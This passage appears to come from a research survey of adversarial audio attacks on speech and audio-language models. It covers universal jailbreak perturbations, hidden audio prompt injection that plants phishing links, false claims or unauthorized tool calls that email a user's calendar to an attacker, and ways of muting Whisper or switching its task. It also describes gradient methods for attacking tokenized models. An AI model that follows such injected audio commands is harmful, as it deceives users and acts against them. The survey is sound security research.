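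Most of the attacks left the model's basic reasoning intact. Gupta and colleagues also gave it 20 easy reasoning questions that it normally answers correctly, and its score stayed close to 100% under these attacks. An attack's success explained only about 12% of the variation in that score.

To test new carriers, they optimized a one-second prefix on four of the five recordings, with no sample louder than 0.1, and placed it before the fifth. A listener hears a brief burst of noise. They repeated this with each recording held out in turn:

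| Recording held out | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gunshots | 36.7% |
| Duck calls | 36.7% |
| Song | 25.0% |
| Mountain question | 23.3% |
| Shout | 20.0% |

The average is 28.3%. All the rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so the test probably used only the 60 hate prompts. Perturbations tailored to the song and the mountain question reached 40% and 33.3%, so using an unseen carrier seems to lower the rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the tailored perturbations could change the whole recording by any amount.

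A prefix trained on all five recordings and played by itself succeeded on 40% of prompts. That figure says nothing about new carriers, because there was no carrier. It does show that the speech or music isn't needed, and that one second of sound is enough. The same clip drew highly toxic text from the model on 14 of 24 harmless prompts, among them prompts in other languages and an empty one. (SALMONN's speech-recognition component often transcribes such noise as hostile first-person speech.)

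In a control test, random noise with no optimization succeeded on 8% of prompts, so the shout's 20% success rate is only 12 percentage points above that baseline. SALMONN's refusals are weak enough that meaningless sound sometimes bypasses them.

The other control started the optimization from complete silence. Over 1,000 rounds, the success rate never rose above 10%, while a run that started from random noise passed 30%. Gupta and colleagues infer that the attack may need some existing structure in the sound to reshape. Another possible explanation is that the optimizer had no gradient to follow. A spectrogram measures energy, which depends on the square of the amplitude, and the gradient of a square is zero when the amplitude is zero. The loss hardly fell during the run from silence, which fits either explanation. Starting from very faint noise would be a simple way to tell them apart.

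Five carriers from one repository are a small sample. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a more demanding test, in which one perturbation for Qwen2-Audio was optimized on audiobook recordings and then tested on unseen speakers, on American, British and Australian callers, and on spoken commands only a second long. The perturbation is meant to trigger chosen behaviours, though, so the test covers new carriers but not refusals.

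### A universal attack without optimization

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also describe a universal jailbreak in *Acoustic Interference*. They select ordinary synthetic speech by trial and error, without computing a gradient or altering any waveform, so the jailbreak isn't an adversarial perturbation.

The researchers first had Bark, a speech generator, read one neutral sentence 5,000 times in randomly chosen voices, and kept a representative subset of the voices. Each of these voices then read three harmless phrases, such as a plea for immediate help. The researchers paired these clips with 64 typed jailbreak prompts, tested the pairs on Qwen2.5-Omni, and ranked the clips by how well they worked, giving most weight to prompts that usually failed on their own. In the attack, the attacker first sends a typed jailbreak prompt alone a few times. If the model keeps refusing, the attacker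 sends the same text with each of the top 30 clips in turn until one succeeds.

On the 64 prompts, the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 51% with text alone to 100%. This perfect score is unsurprising because the ranking was produced with the same model and prompts. In a fairer test on 100 prompts from another collection, WildJailbreak, the rate rose from 48% to 96%.

Much of that increase may come from the extra attempts. Model outputs are partly random, so 30 more tries would get past some refusals with any audio or none. When Wang, Huang and colleagues replaced the top 30 clips with the bottom 30, the rate on the original prompts was still 98%. Plain synthetic speech with no selected voice reached 85%. The choice of voice therefore accounts for at most 15 of the 49 percentage points gained. Sending the text alone another 30 times would show how much the audio contributes.

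The attack's success also depends heavily on the typed prompt. When ordinary harmful requests from old red-teaming conversations replaced polished jailbreak prompts, the attack on Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded only 11% or 42% of the time, depending on the scoring rule.

Wang, Huang and colleagues compare their universal attack with AUDIOJAILBREAK, for which they give success rates of 1.71% on Qwen2-Audio and 20.41% on LLaMA-Omni. Those rates match the averages from AUDIOJAILBREAK's transfer tests, which used perturbations made on other models. This is a reasonable comparison for an attacker without access to the weights, but it doesn't measure how well one perturbation works across many requests. When AUDIOJAILBREAK's universal perturbations were made on the target models themselves, the rates were 42% on Qwen2-Audio and 37.1% on LLaMA-Omni. The LLaMA-Omni rate is slightly above the 32% that Wang,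 Huang and colleagues report for their own attack on that model, although the requests and judges were different.

The selected clips come closer than the optimized perturbations to being universal across models. The researchers ranked the clips using only Qwen2.5-Omni, but the same list raised success rates on all ten models they tested. A different clip may have succeeded each time, however, so the result applies to a list of 30 recordings used in sequence, not to any single recording.

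## Controlled tests of forcing chosen outputs and overriding instructions

The attacks in this section make a model say or do something its user didn't ask for. Jailbreaks get a model to produce content it should refuse, but the output of these attacks may be harmless in itself. Examples include an empty transcript, an English translation of a French speech and a false claim that a recording is silent. These outputs would pass a content filter and cause harm when the user relies on them or other software acts on them.

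Success is easier to define here than for jailbreaks because researchers can check whether the output is empty or matches the chosen text word for word. This avoids much of the disagreement between automatic judges. The user's instruction, c in the attacker's loss, is harder to deal with because the attacker can't see it. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which instructions the researchers used for training and which for testing.

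### A phishing message from a sound clip

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated such an attack in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. Their audio attack targeted PandaGPT, an open model that connects the ImageBind encoder to the Vicuna chatbot. In their scenario, a victim receives a clip by email or messaging app and asks the chatbot to describe it.

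Two simpler methods failed. Adding a spoken instruction to the recording had no effect on PandaGPT. The researchers also considered changing the clip until its encoding matched that of a written instruction. But the encoder, ImageBind, and the chatbot's text vectors were trained separately, so there may be no sound whose encoding is close to that of a given text. ImageBind also compresses a whole clip into one vector the size of a single text token's, which leaves little room for a sentence. Even a perfect match would have replaced the clip's content, so the chatbot could no longer have discussed the clip with the user.

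The method that worked optimized the output with the same cross-entropy loss as the other attacks in this report. When the user asked PandaGPT to describe the sound, one altered clip made it answer with a phishing message.

A second attack, dialog poisoning, lasts beyond the first answer. A chatbot's input for each reply includes the earlier conversation, so for the second reply it consists of the first question, the clip, the first answer and the new question. Bagdasaryan and colleagues perturbed the clip so that the chatbot promised in its first answer to follow an instruction from then on. In their audio example, the instruction was to mention Italy. The perturbation only has to control the first answer, because the chatbot ordinarily tends to follow instructions in the conversation. The researchers could also have inserted the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the instruction seemed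 to come from the user, but software may filter out that marker. With either method, the user can read the planted instruction in the first answer.

The study consists of a few examples. It reports no success rates, and the researchers set no limit on the size of the perturbation. It shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works or whether a listener would notice.

Spoken instructions probably failed because of a limitation in the models of 2023. Newer models follow voice commands, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) exploited this without computing any gradients. The attacks laid spoken instructions over a user's speech and disguised them, for example by whispering, changing the speed or scrambling the frequencies. Some instructions began with a phrase that resembled a system notice. In a sandbox that recorded which tools the model called, the attacks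 succeeded 69.1% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike optimized perturbations, which don't need to contain any words, these recordings contain a real spoken command, however distorted.

### Silencing Whisper and changing its task

A group at the University of Cambridge began with Whisper itself. Its decoder writes text one token at a time, as a language model does. Special tokens specify the language of the audio and whether to transcribe or translate it, and another ends the text.

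In *Muting Whisper* (2024), Raina, Ma and colleagues looked for a sound that would make the decoder end its text immediately. They placed a segment s before each of J training recordings x₁ … x_J and solved

maximize Σⱼ log P(y₁ = end | s ∥ xⱼ)

subject to |sᵢ| ≤ 0.02 for every sample i.

The target is a single token, so the optimizer doesn't have to control a whole sentence. The segment lasts 0.64 seconds and probably sounds like static, because its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. It never overlaps with the speech, so an attacker can play it before a live speaker begins.

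The researchers trained one segment for each of eight Whisper models, using 2,864 audiobook recordings, and tested it on 2,939 others. Between 97.8% and 99.7% of the test recordings produced an empty transcript, and a random segment of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings. For the medium-sized multilingual model, the recordings it failed to silence averaged 43 words without the attack, compared with 17 for those it silenced. The attack still cut the longer recordings' transcripts to 25 words on average, mainly by deleting text.

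The segments also worked on talks, television broadcasts and short clips from volunteers, silencing at least 92% of recordings in every case. They were much less reliable when Whisper was set to translate. On the smallest multilingual model, the segment still silenced 99.9% of French recordings, but on the medium one it silenced only 10.5%. Raina and colleagues suggest that success falls as the source language becomes more distant from English. Their figures for the medium model don't fit this well, since the rate was higher for Korean (15.5%) than for French, and highest for German (50.7%). Another possible explanation is the changed task token. The researchers optimized the segment only for transcription, and a different token puts the decoder in a different state from the start. The language changed at the same time, so the test can't separate the two effects.

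This attack can harm someone other than the speaker. A speaker could use the segment to hide hate speech from automatic moderation, or to protect a private conversation from someone else's transcription software.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, used the same kind of segment to override Whisper's instruction. They set the medium-sized model to transcribe French and tried to make it translate into English instead. They saved Whisper's translation-mode output for each training recording, then optimized the segment to make those translations likely in transcription mode. Because the target differs for each recording, the segment has to change the task rather than force a fixed output.

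They measured success with language-detection software, which estimates the probability that a text is English:

| Maximum amplitude | Length of segment | Average probability of English |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.64 seconds | 42.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 seconds | 62.4% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 seconds | 98.2% |

The limit of 2.0 is twice full volume, so the attack with the best result had effectively no limit on loudness. At the level used for *Muting Whisper*, the attack changed the task for fewer than half of the recordings.

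The 42.9% is an average over outputs that were nearly all either entirely English or entirely French. Stronger attacks moved more recordings into the English group. The segment seems to switch Whisper between two modes it already has, so the attack can only select a task the model has learned to do.

With the strongest segment, Whisper's translations from French scored 17.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, about the same as the 17.4 it scored in translation mode. The attack also produced English more than 95% of the time for German, Russian and Korean, but those translations were worse than Whisper's normal ones. The German score, for example, fell from 18.9 to 13.0. This was partly because the segment sometimes caused Whisper to add extra words. With the attack, 167 of the Russian translations began with "however, it is clear that", a phrase that appeared in only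 one translation without the attack.

### Attacks that depend on the speaker

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) applied this method to two audio-language models, Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech. These models take instructions as written prompts, so there are many more possible instructions to override than with Whisper, which has only two task tokens. The attack again placed one fixed segment before any recording, to make the model either write nothing or perform a different task from the one in the prompt.

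Ma and colleagues also made the attack selective, so that it works only when the speaker is of a chosen gender or speaks a chosen language. Everyone else should get a normal answer, even though the same segment precedes their speech. One way to write these two requirements as a single objective is

maximize Σ_{j in A} log P(t | s ∥ xⱼ) + Σ_{j not in A} log P(yⱼ | s ∥ xⱼ)

where A is the set of recordings with the chosen attribute, t is the attacker's target and yⱼ is the model's ordinary output for recording j. The first sum rewards the attack for working on the chosen group, and the second penalizes it for disturbing anyone else. The segment is identical in both sums, so the model's response has to depend on how the segment combines with features of the voice that follows.

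Evaluating a selective attack requires two success rates, one for how often it affects the chosen group and one for how often it leaves others alone. Selective attacks are also harder to detect. For example, someone who tests a suspicious audio segment only on men's voices would find nothing wrong if it silences only women. An operator might also mistake the resulting failures for ordinary bias in speech recognition.

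### Exact commands with an empty prompt

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* tested whether optimized noise could make Qwen2-Audio write a fixed target text. The researchers, at Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, used three targets: a wake phrase, the wake phrase with an order to delete calendar events, and the wake phrase with an order to send money. The noise was the whole audio input, with no carrier, and the written prompt was empty.

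They tried noises of two and four seconds with a maximum amplitude of 0.01 or 0.1 of full volume, which gives 12 combinations with the three targets. Each optimization ran for 5,000 steps. They then sampled the model's output with ten random seeds per combination. Every output matched its target exactly, including those for two-second noises at the lower amplitude.

The empty prompt makes this task much easier. With no written instruction and no user speech, the noise is the only input that can vary. The model receives the same input in the test as during optimization, so the ten seeds test only whether the result holds when the model samples its words randomly. If a user asked a real question, the model would tend to start answering it, and the noise would have to overcome that tendency for questions the attacker had never seen.

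The researchers chose the empty prompt to represent an assistant that receives only the noise. This is a reasonable model of a phone lying on a table while nobody speaks, but many deployed assistants also receive a hidden text prompt from their developer, which would change the model's input.

The test also covered only Qwen2-Audio's text output. The model wrote the order to delete calendar events, but it was not connected to a calendar. The attack would cause harm only if another component treated the model's output as a command. The researchers acknowledge that their setup leaves out real wake-word detectors and password checks for payments.

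### One recording for many unknown instructions

Chen, Wang and colleagues developed AudioHijack, an attack that addresses both gaps. The attacker alters a recording without knowing what the user will ask about it, and some of the target outputs are tool calls that software can execute.

Like the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this attack optimizes the model's output. To handle unknown instructions, it averages the loss over many of them, much as a universal jailbreak averages over many requests. The loss also includes the penalty on audible changes and a term that increases the model's attention to the altered audio. For models with an audio tokenizer, the attack uses an estimate in place of the missing gradient.

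The main experiment covered 13 models and five kinds of misbehaviour that don't involve tools, with two target sentences for each:

- In auditory blindness, the model claims that the audio is empty or that it can't process sound.
- In prompt refusal, it declines an ordinary request.
- Disinformation means stating a planted falsehood.
- Phishing delivery means giving the user a link under a pretext such as a prize.
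- In persona control, the model announces that it will talk like a pirate or a cat from now on.

For each target, the researchers chose a 15-second carrier at random. They optimized it with 100 user instructions, some written and some spoken, and tested it with 100 others. This gave 13,000 trials, with each model using its normal random sampling. They checked for the target sentence by exact text match, and three language models judged whether the whole answer showed the intended behaviour.

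Across the 13 models, the target sentence appeared in an average of 89% to 95% of trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, and the intended behaviour followed in 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was the only clear exception, showing the intended behaviour in 15% to 42% of trials, while the averages for the other models were above 90%.

The test was less varied than the number of trials suggests. Thirteen models and ten targets make 130 combinations, each with one carrier and 100 questions. The training and test instructions also came from the same two collections, so they were probably similar in style. The results are strong evidence that one recording can still work when the question changes, but weaker evidence of how much success depends on the choice of carrier. In the persona tests, the judges scored a single answer, so the results don't show whether the pirate voice lasted through a longer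 conversation, as it would have to for dialog poisoning.

### Unauthorized tool calls

The sixth kind of misbehaviour was tool misuse. Three of the models, Ultravox, Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, can call external tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave them tools for web search, file download, calendar access and email. The researchers then tried to make the models search the web, download a file from an address the attacker chose, or read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker.

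Some targets were complete tool calls in JSON, the structured format that the surrounding software reads. Others consisted of a sentence agreeing to perform the action, followed by an opening brace to encourage the model to write the call itself. A trial counted as successful only if the model called the tool with valid syntax and the correct arguments.

| Action and form of target | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
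|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, JSON | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Web search, sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| File download, JSON | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| File download, sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% |
| Calendar, then email, sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues report the row averages, which range from 79% to 96%, as the attack's overall success rates. These averages obscure the weakest individual results, which are 59% for Voxtral-Mini in this table and 15% for SpeechGPT in the main experiment.

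JSON targets usually worked better than sentences. Chen, Wang and colleagues think training has made the models too prone to produce structured output. A simpler reason is that a JSON target already contains the whole call, so the attack has succeeded once the model writes it. After writing a target sentence, the model still has to produce a correct call. Ultravox wrote the target sentence, which stated that it would download the file, in 98% of trials but completed the download in only 86%.

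A single JSON target can't cover the two-step action because the email has to include whatever the calendar returns. Attacks on Voxtral-Mini often did worse on this action because the model produced a confirmation request before sending the email. Such a request gives the user a chance to notice an action they never requested. Without it, a tool call may be harder to notice than a phishing message because many applications don't show tool calls to the user.

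### Why training on many instructions matters

Chen, Wang and colleagues used Voxtral-Mini to test how much the attack depends on training with many instructions. When they optimized a recording for just one written and one spoken instruction, it produced the intended behaviour in 18% to 65% of trials with new instructions, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. With many training instructions, the rate was above 77% for every kind. The attention term raised the rate by 11 to 33 percentage points when training used two instructions but by only 1 to 14 when it used many, so it partly makes up for a lack of varied training.

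The attacker doesn't need all 100 instructions. With 20, the success rate stayed above 64% for every kind of misbehaviour, and with 50 it was above 85%. The length of user instructions made little difference, although success fell slightly when they exceeded 100 tokens. Results varied more for spoken instructions than for written ones, which the researchers attribute to differences in speakers and recording conditions.

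These results help explain the perfect score with the empty prompt. An attack can work every time in the one context it was optimized for and still fail with most new questions. The 18% to 65% range is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could expect after preparing for a single question.

Shorter carriers and more random sampling both weakened the attack. On Voxtral-Mini, a 7.5-second carrier produced the intended behaviour at least 63% of the time, and a ten-second carrier at least 75%. Sampling temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and raising it from the default of 0.7 to 1.3 still left the rate above 60%. The success rate for tool misuse fell fastest, probably because a single wrong character can invalidate a call.

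### A short segment in a long recording

All these carriers are much shorter than a meeting or a podcast. To test longer recordings, Chen, Wang and colleagues altered only 15 seconds of each clip from a set of earnings calls. They tried to make Gemma 3n, the smallest of the 13 models, output a false claim about its own hearing.

| Length of clip | Target sentence appeared | Intended behaviour followed | Computing time |
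|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 97% | 32 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 85% | 61 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 95% | 76% | 80 minutes |
| 7 minutes | 82% | 73% | 93 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 78% | 63% | 103 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 58% | 107 minutes |

At three minutes, the planted sentence still appeared every time, but in 15% of trials the judges didn't find the intended behaviour in the answer as a whole. Gemma may have answered that it heard nothing and then discussed the call anyway. At ten minutes, the sentence often didn't appear.

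Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip instead of 15 raised the rate of the intended behaviour back to 89%. That is only 5% of the recording, so length alone offers limited protection. The test stopped at ten minutes because memory use was approaching the limit of the researchers' two graphics cards. It also used only one small model and one of the simplest targets. On Voxtral-Mini, having less audio to alter affected phishing links and tool calls more than other targets, so they might well fail sooner in a long recording.

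## Comparing discrete audio tokens with continuous features as targets

Models that convert sound into discrete tokens seem harder to attack than models that use continuous features. A tokenizer discards most of the information in a recording, which leaves an attacker less to manipulate, and it interrupts the gradient that the attacks described so far depend on. The lost information could make an attack impossible, while the missing gradient only makes a working attack harder to find. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) notes that the input representation affects whether an attacker can manipulate the tokens or the waveform. Attacks on tokenized models have manipulated both.

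### Why the codebook blocks the gradient

For a slice of sound with feature vector e and a codebook with entries c₁ … c_K, the tokenizer outputs

z = argminₖ ‖e − cₖ‖

The language model then uses z to look up a vector Φ in its own table of embeddings, as it does for a word. For a recording x and a loss L, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂Φ · ∂Φ/∂z · ∂z/∂e · ∂e/∂x

Ordinary calculus is enough to compute ∂L/∂Φ through the language model and ∂e/∂x through the encoder, but the two derivatives between them, ∂z/∂e and ∂Φ/∂z, provide no useful gradient. Suppose a codebook has only two entries, at 0 and 1, and the feature is 0.3. The nearest entry is 0, and it stays 0 if the feature rises to 0.49, so ∂z/∂e is zero. At exactly 0.5 the nearest entry changes and the derivative does not exist. The derivative ∂Φ/∂z is not meaningful either, because z is only a label, and entry 500 need not resemble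 entry 501. The attacker's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when a slightly larger change to the sound would alter the token.

A common remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the real codebook choice when computing the output but treats that step as the identity when computing gradients. This works inside a tokenizer, where the codebook vector replaces a feature vector of the same length, but Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that it fails here because the language model's embeddings usually have a different length from the encoder's features. If the embedding Φ has 4,096 numbers and the feature e has 1,280, the gradient for Φ can't be copied to e. Equal lengths wouldn't help much, since nothing makes the tenth number in one vector correspond to the tenth in the other.

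### Optimizing the tokens first and the sound second

Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, avoided the problem by splitting the optimization in two. The first phase ignores sound altogether and looks for audio tokens that make the target text likely. The second looks for a waveform that the tokenizer will convert into those tokens. If wⱼ is the token wanted at position j, the second phase minimizes

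Σⱼ max( ‖eⱼ − c_wⱼ‖² − minᵢ ‖eⱼ − cᵢ‖² + α, 0 )

where i runs over all the other codebook entries. The loss reaches zero when every feature is closer to the wanted entry than to any rival, by a margin α that Kang and colleagues set to 1. It involves only distances, so gradients can flow back to the waveform.

The paper's formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, probably by mistake. The maximum would compare the wanted entry with the farthest rival instead of the nearest. If the squared distances were 4 to the wanted entry, 3 to the nearest rival and 30 to the farthest, the tokenizer would choose the wrong token, yet the printed loss would be zero, while the corrected loss would be 2.

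The perturbation is a clip appended to the spoken request. Another loss term makes the clip resemble an everyday noise, such as a car horn, by using Qwen2-Audio to check whether the clip is only that noise.

Kang and colleagues also found that the optimization often stalled because the target text didn't suit the model. SpeechGPT, an early tokenized model, often repeats the question before answering it, whereas Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with the same structure, recorded how the target model answered the harmless version, and had GPT-4o adapt the typical opening to the original request. On all three models they tested, these adapted openings produced higher success rates than a fixed one-word agreement. WhisperInject, described earlier, is similar but takes the whole target answer from the model.

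The main test used spoken versions of the 520 AdvBench requests and up to 3,000 optimization rounds. A language model trained for this task judged whether each answer was harmful and relevant. The middle column below gives the best result from three text jailbreaks read aloud by a speech synthesizer.

| Model | Unaltered request | Best text jailbreak, read aloud | AdvWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT (discrete) | 5.3% | 17.0% | 60.3% |
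| Qwen2-Audio (continuous) | 1.5% | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| LLaMA-Omni (continuous) | 52.3% | 54.6% | 75.1% |

SpeechGPT has the lowest rate under attack, and Kang and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained extensively on user conversations. But LLaMA-Omni answered more than half of the requests without any attack. Assuming it still answered those under attack, AdvWave broke about 48% of LLaMA-Omni's refusals, 58% of SpeechGPT's and 88% of Qwen2-Audio's. SpeechGPT, the tokenized model, falls between the two continuous ones, so this experiment gives no clear sign that tokens make refusals harder to break.

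AdvWave's better-known result, a success rate of about 99% on GPT-4o, involves no perturbation. A language model reworded each request for up to 30 rounds, and a synthesizer read the reworded request aloud. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 96.2% for AdvWave across 12 models, also without perturbation.

### Searching for tokens without a gradient

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, attacked SpeechGPT without using the language model's gradients. Their attacker has access to the tokenizer and the vocoder, which turns tokens back into sound, and can see the loss for any input. The paper calls this a white-box attack, although most white-box attacks assume more access.

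The attack tokenizes a spoken harmful request and appends 200 random audio tokens. For each added token in turn, it tries several replacements and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on a compliant answer. It repeats this until the model complies, which took 363 iterations on average.

The vocoder then synthesizes the sequence as audio. The tokenizer may convert this audio into slightly different tokens, so the attack adds noise to the waveform and optimizes the noise until the tokens match, much as in AdvWave's second phase.

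Ma, Luo and colleagues tested 60 questions, ten in each of six forbidden categories, and judged the answers mainly by hand:

| Input to SpeechGPT | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful question, read aloud | 23% |
| Fictional plot, read aloud | 30% |
| Hand-written voice jailbreak | 75% |
| Optimized tokens without the question | 83% |
| Question plus optimized tokens | 89% |

The 89% is the average over the six categories, although the paper's abstract presents it as a maximum. The hand-written jailbreak reached 75%, so SpeechGPT's refusals were already fairly easy to get past. The difference between 83% and 89% is about four questions, too few to show that keeping the spoken question helps.

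The search operated directly on the discrete tokens. An attacker who can try replacement tokens and compare losses does not need a gradient. A small vocabulary may even help, because 1,000 possible tokens per position are easier to search than 16,000. Chen, Song and colleagues caution that the attack was built for SpeechGPT and may not work on other models.

### Estimating the gradient with a soft choice

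AudioHijack, the prompt-injection attack by Chen, Wang and colleagues, keeps the optimization in one piece and replaces the missing gradient with an estimate. Instead of choosing a single codebook entry, it gives every entry a weight. In its standard form, this method, called Gumbel-Softmax, computes

wₖ = exp((ℓₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ), with ℓₖ = −‖e − cₖ‖

where gₖ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights spread. The formula printed in the AudioHijack paper takes the logarithm of the negative distance, which is undefined. The logarithm belongs in versions that start from probabilities. Negative distances can already serve as log-probabilities, up to a constant, so the formula doesn't need it.

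Suppose three entries lie at distances 1, 2 and 5 from the feature. Without the noise, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. At a temperature of 10, which Chen, Wang and colleagues used, the weights are 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26. At either temperature, moving the feature slightly towards the second entry raises that entry's weight slightly, which gives the optimizer a direction that brings a token change closer.

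The language model never receives such a blend in normal use, and a perturbation tuned to blends might fail on real tokens. The attack therefore computes the output with a hard choice, giving the highest-scoring entry a weight of 1 and the rest 0, and uses the soft weights only to compute the gradient. The gradient passes from the language model's embeddings to the K weights, then through the distances to the encoder's features, so the embedding and feature vectors can have different lengths.

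The resulting gradient is approximate because it is taken from a smoother function than the one the model computes. This may be why the attack runs for more steps on discrete models than on the others.

### Is a small vocabulary harder to attack?

AudioHijack succeeded across architectures, with SpeechGPT the one clear exception. The planted sentence appeared in only 23% to 57% of SpeechGPT's trials, depending on the kind of misbehaviour, while the averages for the other models were above 91%. Those models include GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, which also use discrete tokens, so tokenization alone can't explain SpeechGPT's resistance.

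Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's greater resistance to attack to its smaller vocabulary. It has 1,000 audio tokens, while the other two discrete models have more than 16,300 each. With fewer tokens, each one covers a larger region of possible features, so a small change to the sound is less likely to produce a different token. The attacker also has fewer tokens to choose from.

The explanation is plausible, but the number of bits reaching the language model also depends on the token rate. GLM-4-Voice receives only 175 bits per second. HuBERT, the encoder behind SpeechGPT's tokens, produces 50 features per second, or up to 500 bits per second before SpeechGPT merges repeated tokens. Even if merging removed half of the tokens, SpeechGPT would receive more bits per second than GLM-4-Voice. If a small vocabulary protects SpeechGPT, it is probably because each token covers a large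 region, not because the model receives few bits per second.

SpeechGPT differs from the other models in several further ways that could produce the same result:

- Its habit of repeating the question works against a planted sentence that has to come first. AdvWave adapts its targets to this habit, while AudioHijack used the same fixed sentences for every model.
- Its codebook comes from clustering HuBERT features. A temperature of 10 may suit the distances in one codebook and give poor gradients in another.
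- It seems to understand speech less well. Peng and colleagues found that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, another tokenized model, gave harmful answers more often to text than to audio, and they attribute this to weak performance on audio. A model that makes little use of what it hears may be harder to steer by sound.

The other attacks on SpeechGPT are also evidence against a hard limit. AdvWave reached 60% and the greedy search 89% with the same kind of 1,000-token vocabulary. Both had an easier task because they tailored each recording to one request, whereas AudioHijack's recordings had to work with unseen instructions. In the greedy attack, the mismatch between target and actual tokens fell sharply once the noise budget reached about 0.04. That is close to the 0.05 that *SPIRIT* allowed on continuous models, although the vocoder had already brought the recording near the target tokens.

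The comparison includes only one small-vocabulary model, so the data can't separate these explanations. A better test would be to train the same language model with codebooks of, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 entries and run the same attack on each.

Peng and colleagues claim more broadly that tokens help a model apply the refusals it learned from text to speech. They compared how often three models gave harmful answers to 246 requests in written and spoken form. GLM-4-Voice's rates were similar, 18.7% for text and 19.5% for speech, while LLaMA-Omni's rose from 9.6% for text to 58.9% for speech. They conclude from this that token-based models are the most promising route to robustness.

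Their third model, Qwen2-Audio, is evidence against this. It uses continuous features, yet its rates were 6.9% and 7.3%, which are as close together as GLM-4-Voice's and much lower. Another table in the same paper gives GLM-4-Voice a rate of 26.4% on the spoken requests, which would widen its gap to almost eight points. Nobody had optimized these recordings, so the comparison shows how well refusals carry over to ordinary speech, not how well they withstand a perturbation.

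### Moving the features before they become tokens

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a model doesn't need to differentiate through the codebook at all. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, push the continuous features far enough from their original values that the tokens change as a consequence. Their attack, T-SemAttack, doesn't use the target model. It computes the perturbation on four surrogates: the encoder of S3Tokenizer (a discrete speech tokenizer), HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, and a classical set of spectral features known as MFCCs. With fₖ for the features from surrogate k, it solves

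minimize 100 · Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) + 0.001 · P(x, δ) + 0.1 · ‖δ‖₂

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every sample i.

The cosine is 1 when the original and altered features point the same way, so minimizing it makes them point in different directions. P penalizes any part of the perturbation that rises above the estimated threshold of hearing given the surrounding speech. The limit of 8/255 is about 0.03, and the attack runs for 500 steps. Using several encoders favours changes that affect all of them, which Zhang and colleagues expect to work on unseen models too.

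The attack changed an average of 99.7% of S3Tokenizer's tokens. Relative to the size of the original signal, the distortion grew from 0.15 in the waveform to 0.77 in the spectrogram and 1.52 in the encoder's output. Random noise of equal energy changed 56% of the tokens, so the codebook doesn't filter out even ordinary noise very well. But many token changes are harmless, because neighbouring codebook entries can stand for similar sounds.

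S3Tokenizer was one of the surrogates, so its result doesn't show that the attack transfers. To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues fed features from other tokenizers to a 135-million-parameter language model trained on clean recordings to recognize spoken commands. With XY-Tokenizer, the score fell from 92.3 on clean speech to 23.1 under attack, compared with 87.8 under random noise.

StableToken, designed to give stable tokens in noisy conditions, provides the most direct comparison of continuous and discrete input, because Zhang and colleagues tested its features both before and after quantization:

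| StableToken input to the language model | Clean speech | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous features, before quantization | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| After quantization | 91.0 | 89.5 | 27.9 |

This comparison used the same encoder and recordings for both kinds of input, and quantization didn't reduce the effect of the attack. The attack lowered the score by about 62 points with continuous features and 63 with quantized ones. Quantization also reduced accuracy somewhat on clean speech.

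The attack also misled complete audio-language models. It raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on one set of English recordings from 3% to 97%. Across 11 combinations of models and datasets, the average word error rate under attack was 58%. These figures provide little evidence about discrete tokens because Zhang and colleagues use "speech tokenizer" for any speech front end, including Qwen2-Audio's continuous encoder.

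T-SemAttack also has no target text. Making a model mishear is much easier than making it say a chosen sentence, so the StableToken result doesn't show that quantized input is equally easy to steer. (The same paper proposes a more robust tokenizer, which belongs with the other defences.)

### Protection or a hidden gradient

The evidence suggests that, for vocabularies of around 16,000 tokens, discreteness mostly hides the gradient from attackers. Once Chen, Wang and colleagues estimated the gradient, they could control GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio about as easily as continuous models. Resistance to plain projected gradient descent is therefore very weak evidence that a tokenized model is robust, because the attack receives no usable gradient and would fail even if a suitable perturbation existed.

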